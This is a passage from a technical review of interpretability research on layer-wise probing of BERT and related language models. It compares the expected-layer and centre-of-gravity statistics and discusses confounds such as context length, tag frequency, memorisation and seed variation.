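On the other hand, some of the length in a coreference dataset comes from how Tenney and colleagues created the negative examples rather than from coreference itself. If they had used only nearby pairs, those examples would have been shorter. An uncontrolled comparison includes this side effect of the dataset along with the real tendency of coreference to span long distances, and controlling for length removes both.

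Treating the natural direct effect as a causal quantity raises another problem. Pearl shows that a formula of this kind gives the direct effect only under certain conditions, chiefly that no unaccounted factor influences both the mediator and the outcome. The type of grammatical relation looks like such a factor for dependencies. *On the Linguistic Representational Power of Neural Machine Translation Models* reports that the relations that benefit little from higher layers mostly involve function words, such as determiners and auxiliary verbs, which are usually next to or near the word they belong to. The short bins probably contain many of these relations and the long bins few. Dependencies in the long bins may have a higher expected layer because they are longer, because they are of a different type, or both.

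Adjusting for the type of relation isn't straightforward, since each task has its own set of labels. The natural direct effect still describes the average difference between two tasks on examples of similar length, but that difference may not come from the kind of linguistic information involved.

### Which comparison to use

Slobodkin and colleagues end with recommendations for future comparisons, and treat both the controlled effect and the natural direct effect as ways to account for context length. The controlled effect is better when a particular length matters, for example when testing whether BERT handles short dependencies before short names. It doesn't require choosing how to weight the bins, but each result depends on the examples in a single bin.

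The natural direct effect suits a researcher who wants one figure that reflects the context lengths in a real dataset. Since the choice of dataset can matter, it makes sense to report both versions for each pair, along with the value for each bin. If the difference changes sign from bin to bin, the average is likely to be misleading and the bin values are more informative.

The ordinary expected layer still works for describing one particular collection of text, as long as the mix of context lengths is reported with it. Non-overlapping ranges are stronger evidence than either effect that one kind of linguistic information comes before another, but they don't rule out the possibility that other differences between the datasets explain the order, such as how common the words are or which labels the examples have.

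## Splitting the examples by tag, word frequency, surface cues and word distance

Besides context length, the test examples of a task differ in whether their words are ambiguous, how rare their labels are, and whether they also occur in the training set. If such a property affects the layer at which a probe succeeds, the mix of examples could move the expected layer, as it did when Slobodkin and colleagues varied context length. Most studies that sort examples by these properties did not compute the expected layer, so they can show that examples within a task differ, but not how far the expected layer would move.

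### Parts of speech in Dutch

De Vries and colleagues examined part-of-speech tagging in BERTje, a Dutch BERT, and in multilingual BERT, which Google trained on 104 languages. For each model, they trained one probe on the embeddings and one on each of the 12 layers, for a total of 26 probes. For 85% of the 11,581 test words, all 26 probes gave the right tag. They set these words aside and studied the remaining 1,720.

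Probe scores changed across layers in different ways for different tags. For closed classes, such as determiners and pronouns, scores rose over about the first six layers and then mostly levelled off. Probes identified nouns and names early, while scores for verbs kept improving over more layers. Adjectives and adverbs became harder to identify in the higher layers.

The predicted tag for a single word could also change from one layer to another and then change back. In a Dutch sentence about "free but responsible" people, "maar" ("but") is a conjunction. The multilingual model's probes labelled it an adverb in layers 3 to 7, but a conjunction in the layers below and above. A cumulative probe might avoid this mistake because it can still use the lowest layers.

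These results come from single-layer probes, and the study gives no expected layer for any tag. A late decline, like the one for adjectives, might hardly affect a cumulative score. But the longer rise for verbs could give them a higher expected layer than nouns, though nobody has tested this on these data. The groups are also small. The study leaves six tags out of its charts because their scores were low and fluctuated randomly.

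The researchers kept only words that at least one probe got wrong. The drawback is that the probes' own errors determined the sample. But words that every probe gets right don't affect the expected layer, so the sample is close to the part of the data that does. It has a larger share of names and a smaller share of prepositions than the full test set, so counting tags in the full test set would be a poor guide to which tags matter for the expected layer.

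There is also some evidence of stability across datasets. De Vries and colleagues trained tagging and dependency probes on Wikipedia articles and on news, and the mixing weights were mostly the same. This is evidence about the centre of gravity more than the expected layer, and two kinds of edited prose probably have similar mixes of tags anyway.

Larger models also form next-word predictions at different layers for different word classes. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reads off a provisional prediction at each layer of Pythia-6.9B and Llama3-8B. When the model's final prediction was a determiner, that word first reached the top rank around layer 5 on average, compared with about layer 20 for nouns, verbs and adjectives. This measures when a prediction forms, not when a probe can read a word's class. Determiners are also very common, so their early prediction may partly reflect frequency.

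### Words with a less usual tag

Many words can have more than one tag. A probe that uses only the embeddings can learn each word's most frequent tag and be right most of the time. Recognizing the less frequent tags requires context, so one might expect them to become readable in deeper layers.

Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021) found further evidence for this in *Conditional probing*. They trained one probe on the embeddings alone and another on the embeddings joined to a layer's vectors, and took the difference in performance as the layer's contribution. Ordinary probing had suggested that part-of-speech information decays in the later layers of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT. Their method showed that only the information already in the embeddings decayed, while the rest lasted into deeper layers.

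Kunz and Kuhlmann then tested the expectation directly. They used seven 12-layer BERT models, one each for Czech, English, Finnish, German, Hebrew, Swedish and Turkish. They scored the probes separately on words with their most frequent tag and on words with any other tag, and averaged accuracy over ten random seeds.

Their metrics are either global, with the embeddings as the baseline, or local, with the previous layer as the baseline. Below, A(l) is the accuracy of a probe on layer l alone, and A(l, k) is the accuracy of a probe on layers l and k joined.

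| Metric | Formula |
|---|---|
| Global baselined | A(l) − A(0) |
| Global conditional | A(l, 0) − A(0) |
| Local baselined | A(l) − A(l−1) |
| Local conditional | A(l, l−1) − A(l−1) |

The local metrics have almost the same form as the differential score of Tenney and colleagues, S(l) − S(l−1), but their probes can use different layers. The local baselined metric compares two single layers instead of two cumulative probes, so it turns negative when information fades. The local conditional metric also lets the probe use the previous layer, but no earlier ones. If information appears at layer 2, fades by layer 5 and returns at layer 6, the conditional metric counts it as a gain twice, whereas a cumulative probe would ideally gain from it once.

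For each metric, Kunz and Kuhlmann reported the layer with the highest value. The table gives the averages over the seven models.

| Metric | Most frequent tag | Other tag |
|---|---|---|
| Global baselined | 3.6 | 6.1 |
| Global conditional | 7.3 | 7.6 |
| Local baselined | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Local conditional | 2.1 | 1.3 |

The less usual tags peak deeper than the most frequent tags in all seven models on the global baselined metric, by an average of 2.5 layers. On the local metrics, their largest gain comes about one layer earlier on average, and in no model does it come later. The two groups hardly differ on the global conditional metric, and the small difference depends on Turkish, where the peaks are at layers 3 and 11. The most frequent tags peak later in four of the other models.

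The global and local results are compatible. Layer 1 is the first to use neighbouring words, which help a lot with words that are tagged wrongly from the embeddings alone. Accuracy on the less usual tags can therefore rise sharply at layer 1 and then keep rising slowly until layer 6. Accuracy on the most frequent tags starts much higher and has less room to improve.

Kunz and Kuhlmann report the layer with the largest gain and the share of all local conditional gains that comes from the first few layers. The share is more informative, because the layer with the largest gain doesn't show how the other gains are spread. The study did not compute an expected layer, so we can't conclude that it is lower for the less usual tags.

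| Layers | Most frequent tag | Other tag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.5% | 35.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 54.0% | 61.8% |
| 1 to 3 | 75.7% | 76.5% |

An average layer weighted by these gains would equal 12 minus the sum of the cumulative shares at layers 1 to 11. The three rows in the table lower this average by only about 0.2 layers more for the less usual tags than for the others, and the remaining eight shares could enlarge or reverse that difference. A reversal is quite possible in English, where the less usual tags have a larger cumulative share than the others after layer 1 (46% to 31%) but a smaller one after layer 3 (75% to 83%).

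The expected layer depends on the size of the gains as well as the layers where they occur. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of the words in a test set have a less usual tag, and that context raises accuracy by 20 points on these and by one point on the rest. In a set of 1,000 words, context adds 10 correct answers among the 50 unusual cases and 9.5 among the other 950. The unusual cases would have just over half the weight in the expected layer, so a small change in the number of ambiguous words could change it noticeably if the two groups' expected layers were far apart.

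Rules about rare labels may have similar effects. *Understanding Probe Behaviors through Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2023) reports an experiment with speech models in which probes had to identify spoken words. Changing the minimum number of examples required to include a word changed the shape of the layer-by-layer curve. This change affected both the examples and the set of possible labels, and the study did not compute an expected layer, so the result only hints at how such a rule might affect the statistic.

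### Parents, grandparents and seven different models

In a second comparison, Kunz and Kuhlmann had the probe predict the relative position of a word's parent or grandparent in the dependency tree. A word's parent is the word it depends on, and its grandparent is the parent's parent. In "The concert caused a major stir", the parent of "The" is "concert" and its grandparent is "caused". Earlier work on recurrent networks had found that information about grandparents was encoded in deeper layers than information about parents.

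The best layers gave weak support for that order. They averaged 6.1 for parents and 6.7 for grandparents by the global baselined metric, and 2.1 for both by the local one. The share of the gains that came from the first two layers fit the order better. It was 47% for parents and 40% for grandparents, and it was lower for grandparents in six of the seven models.

Grandparents are often further away than parents, as in the example, and the researchers excluded only distances above 15 positions. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the extra step in the tree from the extra distance in the sentence.

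The results differed more between models than between tasks. For parents, the first two layers supplied 73% of the gains in the Czech model but 17% in the Hebrew and Turkish ones. For the less usual tags, layer 1 alone supplied from 3% of the gains in Turkish to 55% in Finnish. Neither pair of tasks came in the same order in all seven models, however the early layers were grouped.

The models also differ in their training text and some training details, so Kunz and Kuhlmann do not attribute this to the languages. The probes' training data came from only 1,000 sentences, which may have added noise. A result for one BERT may not hold for another of the same size.

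### Examples that a probe can memorise

Test examples can also be easy because they repeat the training data. If "Google" always has the label "organisation" in the training set, a probe can memorise the pair and label "Google" correctly without using the context. *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets* (Ray Choudhury and Kalra, 2023) looked for such shortcuts in 17 datasets, including those for the eight tasks in the original expected-layer study.

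Their main rule covers test examples that also occur in the training set with a single label. A second rule covers test examples that occur there with several labels, if guessing in proportion to those labels gives the right answer. The researchers removed the examples covered by each rule and scored the same trained probes on the rest. They did this for BERT-base and a copy with random weights, which has learned nothing about language.

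The table shows the results of the main rule for probes with a hidden layer. The falls in score are percentages of the original score. The last column repeats the expected layers that Tenney and colleagues found in BERT-large.

| Task | Examples solvable by the rule | Fall in score, BERT | Fall in score, random weights | Expected layer, BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech tagging | 98.1% | 14.8% | 65.0% | 3.4 |
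| Entities | 70.5% | 5.4% | 35.5% | 4.6 |
| Constituents | 45.0% | 10.8% | 18.9% | 3.8 |
| Dependencies | 38.0% | 6.7% | 27.0% | 5.7 |
| Coreference | 36.6% | 0.8% | 0.8% | 9.5 |
| Semantic roles | 32.1% | 5.2% | 14.6% | 6.5 |
| Semantic proto-roles | 5.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% | 9.9 |
| Relation classification | 3.4% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 9.4 |

For most tasks with many repeated examples, scores fell far more for the probes on random vectors than for those on BERT's vectors, evidently because the random-vector probes had relied more on memorising. On the remaining words in the part-of-speech test, BERT's probe still scored 83%, compared with 28% for the random copy. This supports the view that BERT's vectors contain real part-of-speech information, but the ordinary test set makes it hard to see how much.

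The 98% figure for part-of-speech tagging is hard to reconcile with the other evidence. If nearly all test words had only one tag in the training data, a probe on BERT's embeddings should score higher than roughly 88%. The figure may include many words that recur with more than one tag, so it is safer to treat it as a measure of overlap between the training and test sets.

Coreference labels are also imbalanced. About 78% of the test pairs are negative, so a probe can score well by mostly predicting the negative label. With a simple linear probe, scores even rose after the researchers removed the solvable examples. When they balanced the labels, the random copy's score again fell more than BERT's.

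The study used only the vectors from the top layer, so it didn't measure the effect of depth directly. However, the first and last columns of the table rank the tasks in nearly opposite orders, with a rank correlation of about −0.86. Neither study tested this relation, and with only eight tasks it could easily have another explanation. The three tasks that label a single span have the highest shares of solvable examples and the lowest expected layers. Single words and names recur more often than pairs of phrases, and they may need less context for reasons unrelated to how often they recur.

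Removing the solvable examples might not raise the expected layer either, because examples that every probe gets right don't count towards it. A researcher could test this by scoring existing cumulative probes on the filtered test sets, without training new ones.

### Distance and other properties of a sentence

In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) examined what makes a grammatical link hard to recover in larger models. They trained structural probes, which rebuild a sentence's dependency tree from distances between word vectors, on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-7B and BERT-large. They sorted the links by the number of positions between the two words, the link's depth in the tree, and the probability the model gave each word.

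Accuracy fell as the words moved further apart and as links became more deeply nested, while unexpected words made little difference. Distance and nesting often go together in ordinary text, so the researchers also built 80,000 artificial sentences to vary the two more systematically. Adding adverbs, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", separates subject and verb without adding another noun. A distance of three words lowered accuracy by about 40 percentage points. In sentences with clauses nested inside one another, probes were best at recovering the innermost subject and verb. These are the deepest in the tree but also the closest together, so distance evidently mattered more than nesting there.

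A competing noun can also cause probe errors. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", probes tended to link "are" to "cabinet" as well as to "keys". They made more errors when the nearby noun agreed with the verb in number. Two test sets with the same word distances could therefore differ in difficulty if one had more competing nouns.

Some of this may come from the probes. Diego-Simón and colleagues point out that adjacent words dominate the training data, which could bias a probe towards short links. They also took all their vectors from layer 16, so the study shows that links within one task differ in difficulty, but it can't show whether longer links become readable at a higher layer.

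Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) later covered the missing layers in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*. They trained structural probes throughout five models, including BERT-base, GPT-2 and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J. In all five, accuracy fell steeply over the first few words of distance and then flattened out. Deeper layers were more likely to recover long links, as one would expect if distance affects depth. The researchers trained one probe at each point in the model and did not compute the expected layer.

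They also found that the effect of distance depends on the grammatical relation. Accuracy declined steadily with the logarithm of the distance for negation, but barely changed for complement clauses, even though these links covered the widest range of distances. An example of a complement clause link is the one between "think" and "needs" in "I think he needs cookies". Across 42 relations in BERT-base, the average distance, its spread and the variety of head words (the words on which others depend) together explained about 74% of the variation in accuracy. Relations with more varied head words were harder to recover, even after the researchers controlled for distance. Matching two sets of links by distance would therefore leave other differences between them.

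The results for GPT-2 suggest that lower accuracy does not necessarily mean a higher expected layer. Vigneaux and colleagues found that the model's accuracy also falls with distance. But in *Derivational Probing*, its main-clause links did not have a clearly higher expected layer than its links inside phrases, even though the main-clause links are probably longer.

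## Re-analysis of the published scores, and variation between sentences and seeds

Tenney and colleagues judged by eye that their results followed the pipeline order. Three years later, Niu and colleagues tested whether the same published values correlated with that order. They also built a probe, GridLoc, to measure how much the layers that a probe relies on vary between sentences and training runs. They call the evidence for a pipeline inconclusive at best, even though the expected layer did very well in their test.

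### Correlations across eight tasks

Niu and colleagues ordered the eight tasks from part-of-speech tagging to relation classification and correlated this order with three statistics from the 2019 study. The intervals in the last column come from a standard approximation for eight data points, not from Niu and colleagues.

| Statistic | Correlation with pipeline order | p-value | Approximate 95% interval |
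|---|---|---|---|
| Expected layer | 0.933 | 0.0005 | 0.67 to 0.99 |
| Centre of gravity | 0.319 | 0.44 | −0.50 to 0.84 |
| Unevenness of the gains | −0.869 | 0.005 | −0.98 to −0.42 |

Unevenness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the differential scores from a uniform distribution. Its correlation is negative, so tasks later in the pipeline tend to have gains spread more evenly over the layers.

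With only eight tasks, one or two can decide the result. The test puts proto-roles and relation classification last, although the classical pipeline has no fixed place for them. For the other six tasks, the rounded values from the 2019 study give a correlation with the pipeline order of about 0.89 for the expected layer and 0.86 for the centre of gravity, so both statistics broadly support that order. The large contrast between the two statistics therefore comes almost entirely from proto-roles and relation classification.

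### Late gains or evenly spread gains?

The order of the tasks is so closely related to the spread of their gains that a high expected layer may mean either that the information becomes available high in the model or that it becomes available gradually across all the layers. The invented scores below illustrate both cases for a model with eight contextual layers.

| Layer | Task A | Task B | Task C |
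|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 6 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 7 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Expected layer | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Divergence from an even spread (bits) | 0 | 2 | 3 |

Tasks A and B have the same expected layer, but only B is localized around a particular layer. Task A also has a higher expected layer than task C, although scores on A start to improve at layer 1 and scores on C don't improve until layer 4.

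If a task's gains were spread evenly over the 24 layers of BERT-large, its expected layer would be 12.5, which is higher than the value for any of the eight tasks. Every task makes its largest gain in one of the first four layers, so spreading the gains more evenly will usually raise the expected layer. This effect could account for the whole published range. Suppose that each task makes part of its gain at layer 1 and the rest in equal steps over layers 2 to 24. If 80% of the gain is at layer 1, the expected layer is 3.4, the value for part-of-speech tagging. If about 26% is at layer 1, it is 9.9, the value for proto-roles. The tasks in this example all peak at layer 1 and differ only in how much of their gain occurs there.

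Niu and colleagues conclude that the data fit a rival description equally well, in which surface, syntactic and semantic information run in parallel through all the layers and the semantic information is more dispersed. They consider the last three tasks (coreference, proto-roles and relation classification) impossible to localize. They also report a correlation of magnitude 0.879 between a task's difficulty and the spread of its gains, so the order of the tasks could partly reflect their difficulty, from easy to hard.

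This is a strong argument against saying that BERT handles coreference "at layer 9 or 10", but a weaker one against the claim that coreference comes later on average. When a task's gains continue for longer, more of its examples do become solvable later. The case for dispersion is also stronger for proto-roles and relation classification, where the mixing weights are close to uniform, than for coreference, where the probe favours the upper half of the model.

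### Can layer numbers be averaged?

Niu and colleagues also object to the formula itself, which multiplies gains by layer numbers. They consider this a statistical fallacy because they regard layer numbers as ordinal data, like finishing places in a race. Places give the order of the runners but not the gaps between them, so the average of first and third place need not correspond to the performance of the runner in second.

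They call the expected layer "more of a layer torque". Torque is force multiplied by distance from a pivot, so a small force far from the pivot can balance a large one close to it. Similarly, in the numerator of the expected layer, a gain of one point at layer 20 counts as much as a gain of ten points at layer 2. Dividing by the total gain turns this torque into a balance point, but each gain is still weighted by its layer number.

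As an alternative, they ranked each task's 24 differential scores by size and correlated the ranks with depth, which uses only the order of the layers. They had to read the ranks from unlabelled histograms. The result still correlates with the pipeline order (−0.793), but less strongly than unevenness does. The negative sign means that later tasks have relatively more of their larger gains in the upper layers. By this measure, coreference is slightly shallower than constituents, although its expected layer is almost six layers higher. But ranks ignore the size of the gains, so the order of many tiny gains in the upper layers, which may be mostly noise, can outweigh a few large gains.

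The best reply to the ordinal objection is that layer numbers count steps of computation. A vector at layer 8 has gone through exactly twice as many steps as one at layer 4, so an average number of steps is meaningful. But layers need not contribute equally, and in newer models they clearly don't. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the size of each layer's output with the size of the vector it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio dropped sharply around the middle of the model and recovered only in the last few layers. Skipping a layer in the second half also had much less effect on later layers than skipping one in the first half.

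*The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (2026) cites several studies in which researchers removed large parts of a trained model with negligible loss. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (2026) adds that the number of layers sets only a model's potential depth, and that pre-training determines whether the layers compute something together. Joint computation is a problem for the expected layer, which assigns the whole gain to the layer that completes the computation. Most of this evidence comes from models that process text from left to right, so it does not show how unequal BERT's layers are.

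A researcher can check whether unequal steps matter for a particular pair of tasks. This check is a small extension of the formula and does not come from Niu and colleagues. Give each layer l a positive width u(l) for the amount of work it does, and let F(l) be the share of the total gain that a task has reached by layer l, with F(0) = 0. The average depth is then

E = Σ u(l) [1 − F(l−1)], summed over l = 1 to L

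If all the widths are 1, this is the ordinary expected layer. The difference between tasks A and C is

E_A − E_C = Σ u(l) [F_C(l−1) − F_A(l−1)]

If one task has reached a larger share of its gain than the other at every layer below the top, it comes first whatever the widths of the layers. The ranking then depends only on the order of the layers, so the objection doesn't apply to it. If the two curves cross, the ranking also depends on the widths. In the table, task A is ahead of task C up to layer 3 and behind from layer 4. With equal widths, C comes first, at 4.0 compared with 4.5 for A. If the lower four layers count double, A comes first, at 7.75 compared with 8.0 for C.

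### From scores to weights

The differential scores of Tenney and colleagues are differences between the probes' scores on evaluation data, although training determines the probes and their mixing weights. Niu and colleagues, who distrust these scores as well as the averaging, mistakenly write that the scores are learned and so are not the actual differences in F1 between layers. Yet they themselves define each differential score as one probe's score minus the previous one's, and the legend on the poster by Tenney and colleagues describes the differential scores as improvements in F1.

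Their other criticisms of the scores don't depend on this mistake. Since an extra layer sometimes lowers a probe's score, the score must also reflect how well the probe generalises. Differences between layers can also be tiny. In an earlier study of BERT-base by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah (2019), the verb-tense probes at layers 6 and 11 scored within 0.3 percentage points of each other.

GridLoc therefore relies on attention weights instead of scores. For each layer, a small recurrent network reads the sentence's vectors and gives every token a weight, and the probe uses these weights to average the vectors into one. The probe then computes a weight for each layer from the averaged vectors, averages again, and passes the result to a classifier. Unlike in scalar mixing, the layer weights depend on the sentence, so the probe can give the most weight to layer 4 for one sentence and to layer 10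 for another.

### Ten sentence-level tasks

Niu and colleagues ran GridLoc on BERT-base with the ten tasks that Jawahar and colleagues had used. Most of these tasks concern a whole sentence, not a labelled span. For each task, the table gives the best single layer in the earlier study and the standard deviation, across sentences, of the layer that GridLoc weights most heavily.

| Task | Level | What the probe predicts | Best layer, earlier study | Spread in GridLoc (layers) |
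|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | Surface | How long the sentence is | 3 | 1.47 |
| Word content | Surface | Which target word it contains | 4 | 0.79 |
| Tree depth | Syntactic | How deep its grammatical tree is | 6 | 0.58 |
| Top constituents | Syntactic | Its sequence of main phrases | 7 | 1.03 |
| Bigram shift | Syntactic | Whether two neighbouring words were swapped | 9 | 1.95 |
| Tense | Semantic | The tense of the verb | 9 | 2.36 |
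| Subject number | Semantic | Whether the subject is singular or plural | 6 | 1.19 |
| Object number | Semantic | Whether the object is singular or plural | 7 | 0.90 |
| Odd man out | Semantic | Whether a noun or verb was replaced | 12 | 1.59 |
| Coordination inversion | Semantic | Whether two joined clauses were swapped | 9 | 0.95 |

To test for a pipeline, they numbered the three levels from 1 to 3 and computed Kendall's τ. This statistic counts the pairs of tasks in the expected order, subtracts those in the reverse order, and scales the result to lie between −1 and 1. For the best layers of the earlier study, τ is 0.596 with all ten tasks and 0.269 without the surface tasks. It drops so much because both surface tasks peak below all the others. Of the 15 pairs of one syntactic and one semantic task, eight are in the expected order, three are reversed and four are tied.

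Each GridLoc probe was trained for 30 epochs, or passes through the training data, with each of 20 random seeds, which fix random choices such as the probe's starting weights. Counting every epoch of every run gives 600 data points per task. The correlation with the pipeline was 0.503 across all ten tasks and 0.134 without the surface tasks. BERT's layers evidently separate surface information from the rest, but in this test they hardly separate syntax from semantics.

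Niu and colleagues consider the larger number of data points more robust. It does reduce the influence of any one run, but the 30 epochs of a run are successive states of the same probe, and in one run the layer weights did not settle until about epoch 15. The comparison between syntax and semantics still depends on eight tasks, however many runs are added.

The task labels are a more serious problem. One of the paper's reviewers doubted that "syntactic" and "semantic" were the right names, since tense and number are arguably grammatical properties, and Niu and colleagues agreed. If the three tasks on tense and number count as syntactic, τ for the earlier study's best layers rises from 0.269 to about 0.60, with ten pairs in the expected order, two tied and none reversed. That leaves only two semantic tasks, too few to establish a pipeline, but a result that changes this much with the labels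 can't rule one out either.

*Some Tokens Behave like Magnets* (2026) provides newer evidence for some separation, from causal tests in BERT with vectors that it calls magnets. Magnets from early layers affected a chosen syntactic task more than a chosen semantic or pragmatic one, and magnets from late layers did the opposite. The tests cover only a few English tasks.

### Variation between sentences

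GridLoc's preferred layer varies a good deal within a task. Niu and colleagues write that the standard deviation is at least one layer in all but two of the ten tasks, though their table shows this for only six. The standard deviation is just below one layer for object number and coordination inversion. For tense, it is 2.4 layers in a 12-layer model.

The average is still precise despite this variation. With 1,000 sentences and a standard deviation of 2.4, its standard error is less than 0.1 layers. But the average may describe few individual sentences well, and a real difference of one layer between two tasks' averages may not hold in BERT from sentence to sentence. Suppose two tasks average layers 6 and 7, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 2. If you pick one sentence from each task at random, the task with the higher average will have the higher layer only about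 64% of the time.

Some of the variation has a linguistic pattern. In nine of the ten tasks, GridLoc usually focused on the same token at every layer, such as the verb for tense. In the tenth, tree depth, it focused on different kinds of words at different layers. On average, prepositions received the most attention around layer 3 and nouns around layer 7. Part of speech is a single level of the pipeline, so it is hard to reconcile this difference in depth with one layer per level. A test set with more prepositions could therefore also have a lower average layer.

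It is less clear whether harder inputs need more layers. Csordás and colleagues computed a "depth score", the average layer number weighted by each layer's effect on later computations. This score did not change with the difficulty of maths problems or the number of reasoning steps in a question. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) found some evidence that models reach plausible predictions at earlier layers on easier tasks, most strongly for models trained with fewer constraints. Neither study used linguistic probes, so they provide only indirect evidence about what GridLoc measured.

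### What attention weights can show

Variation in GridLoc's weights does not necessarily reflect variation in BERT. Niu and colleagues acknowledge the disagreement over whether attention weights explain a model's decisions, but consider them a good indicator of which features matter. They also argue that the weights avoid overfitting because they are not what training optimises, but this is doubtful, since training adjusts them, along with the rest of the probe, to reduce the classifier's errors.

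Redundancy between layers is another difficulty. If layers 6 and 7 contain almost the same information about tense, a probe can use either and make the same predictions. Which one it uses may then depend on random starting values or small differences between sentences. As with scalar mixing, the weights also depend on the length of each layer's vectors.

Recording only the layer with the highest weight can make the variation look larger than it is. Suppose the two highest weights are 0.11 at layer 5 and 0.10 at layer 11. If the two weights swap, the top layer moves by six, but the centre of gravity moves by only 0.06. A standard deviation of two layers in GridLoc therefore doesn't mean that an expected layer or a centre of gravity would vary by two layers.

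### Variation between seeds

In GridLoc's results for bigram shift, the variation between sentences depended on the random seed. With one seed, the standard deviation across sentences was 2.16 layers, and many sentences had their highest weight at layer 12. With another, it was 0.78 layers, and there was no such group at layer 12. BERT and the test sentences were the same both times, so the difference must come from how the probe was trained.

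Probe scores also depend on the seed. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, trained part-of-speech probes on ELMo with several seeds. Layer 1 was more accurate than layer 2 with one seed (97.48% to 97.31%) and less accurate with another (97.38% to 97.48%). Layer 2's score changed by only 0.17 points, but an error of about that size in one score would be enough to close the gap between part-of-speech tagging and constituents in BERT-large.

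Scores still vary between seeds in recent models. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained syntax probes with three seeds and found that the standard deviation of their scores ranged from 0 to 6.4 percentage points. The largest was for a Gemma 4 model, which scored 60.4%, 47.9% and 62.5%. All the scores in the study are multiples of 1/48, which suggests a very small test set, so larger datasets should give steadier results.

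Changing the language model's own seed is a stricter test, because it produces a different BERT. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and colleagues (2023), in *Subspace Chronicles*, probed five versions of BERT-base that differed in their random starting weights, using nine tasks and one set of layer weights per task. The centre of gravity varied little between the versions, although the directions in which the vectors encoded the information differed by more than 80 degrees out of a possible 90. This is the best evidence that depth can be a stable property of a type of model, at least when the statistic averages over many sentences and layers. Kunz and Kuhlmann found large differences between BERT models, but those models had different training texts as well as different starting weights.

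van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, extended this kind of test to left-to-right models, with ten seeds for each of five sizes. The linguistic information that their probes recovered was similar across seeds, but their main results do not include the depth of each task.

The depth at which a probe finds a task depends more on the length of training than on the seed. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues found that early in training, the centre of gravity fell into the lower half of BERT for all nine tasks, then climbed until about step 10,000. The tasks continued to separate in depth until about step 500,000, long after most probe scores had levelled off. A pipeline-like order therefore appears late in training, and a probe on an earlier checkpoint of the same model could find most tasks at nearly the same depth.

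## Checks with other measures of depth

The order of tasks in BERT would be more convincing if other ways of measuring depth gave the same order, but each method measures something different. For example, information might first appear at layer 2, stay readable up to layer 10, and affect the model's output only from layer 8.

| Question | How researchers test it |
|---|---|
| Where does the information first appear? | Cumulative probes and the expected layer |
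| Where is it readable? | A probe on one layer at a time, or comparisons between that layer's vectors |
| Where does the model use it? | Changing a layer or its vectors and measuring the effect on the output |

### Vector length and mixing weights

The centre of gravity treats a layer's mixing weight as a sign of how much information the layer encodes about a task. Fayyaz and colleagues used XLNet, a model related to BERT, to show why this can be misleading. In scalar mixing, a layer's contribution depends on both its weight and the length of its vectors (their norm). Suppose the vectors of layer 0 have length 1 and those of layer 1 have length 50. With equal weights, layer 0 would make up only about 2% of the mix. For both layers to contribute equally, layer 0 would need a weight of 0.98, even if the two were equally informative.

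XLNet comes close to this case, because its embedding vectors are far shorter than those of its other layers. Toshniwal and colleagues had earlier found a large mixing weight on the embeddings in a coreference task, and concluded that XLNet relied heavily on them. Fayyaz and colleagues argue that the large weight compensated for the short vectors. BERT's vectors have similar lengths in every layer, so its published centres of gravity are less doubtful, although even small differences might matter. One remedy is to scale all vectors to the same length before mixing them.

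The expected layer is less affected by vector length, because it is calculated from the probes' scores and uses mixing only inside each probe. If a probe learns a larger weight to make up for short vectors, its score should hardly change. But on a small dataset, training might stop before the weights have adjusted, which would make some scores too low.

### Counting bits instead of errors

Fayyaz and colleagues avoided mixing weights by applying minimum description length probing, a method from Voita and Titov, to each layer separately. The method treats labelling as sending a message. Alice and Bob both have the model's vectors, but only Alice has the correct labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible.

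Without a probe, sending a label takes log₂(K) bits, where K is the number of possible labels, so one of four labels takes 2 bits. A probe that predicts the labels well makes the message shorter. If it gives the correct label a probability of p, an efficient code uses −log₂(p) bits. This is 0.15 bits for a probability of 0.9, 1 bit for 0.5 and 3.3 bits for 0.1.

Bob doesn't have Alice's trained probe, so the message also has to include the bits he needs to learn it. In Fayyaz and colleagues' version, Alice sends a small first portion of the labels without a probe. She and Bob then train identical probes on that portion, and she uses hers to encode the next one. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat this until Bob has the full set. If a probe can learn the task from a few examples, the later portions take few bits. The total number of bits, called the minimum description length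 (MDL), therefore reflects both how easily a probe learns the task and how accurate it becomes.

Compression is the number of bits needed to send all the labels without a probe, divided by the number needed with one. For 1,000 examples with four possible labels, the message takes 2,000 bits without a probe. If it takes 500 bits with one, the compression is 4.

Description length can reveal differences that don't show up in accuracy. When Voita and Titov probed ELMo for part-of-speech tags, the probes on layers 1 and 2 were almost equally accurate, but encoding the tags took 20% more bits with layer 2. On the embeddings, the probe was more accurate on randomly assigned tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random tags took 302,000 bits to encode and the real ones 173,000.

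### Five tasks in three models

Fayyaz and colleagues applied the method to the 12-layer versions of BERT, XLNet and ELECTRA. XLNet is trained to predict words in a shuffled order, and ELECTRA to detect which words another network has replaced. For each task, the researchers computed a centre of gravity across the layers, weighting each layer by its compression.

The paper presents the centres in a chart, but they can be calculated from the compressions it lists for every layer. The first number in each cell below is the centre as the paper defines it. The second, which is not part of the paper's analysis, is the centre when the compression of layer 0 is subtracted from that of every layer before averaging.

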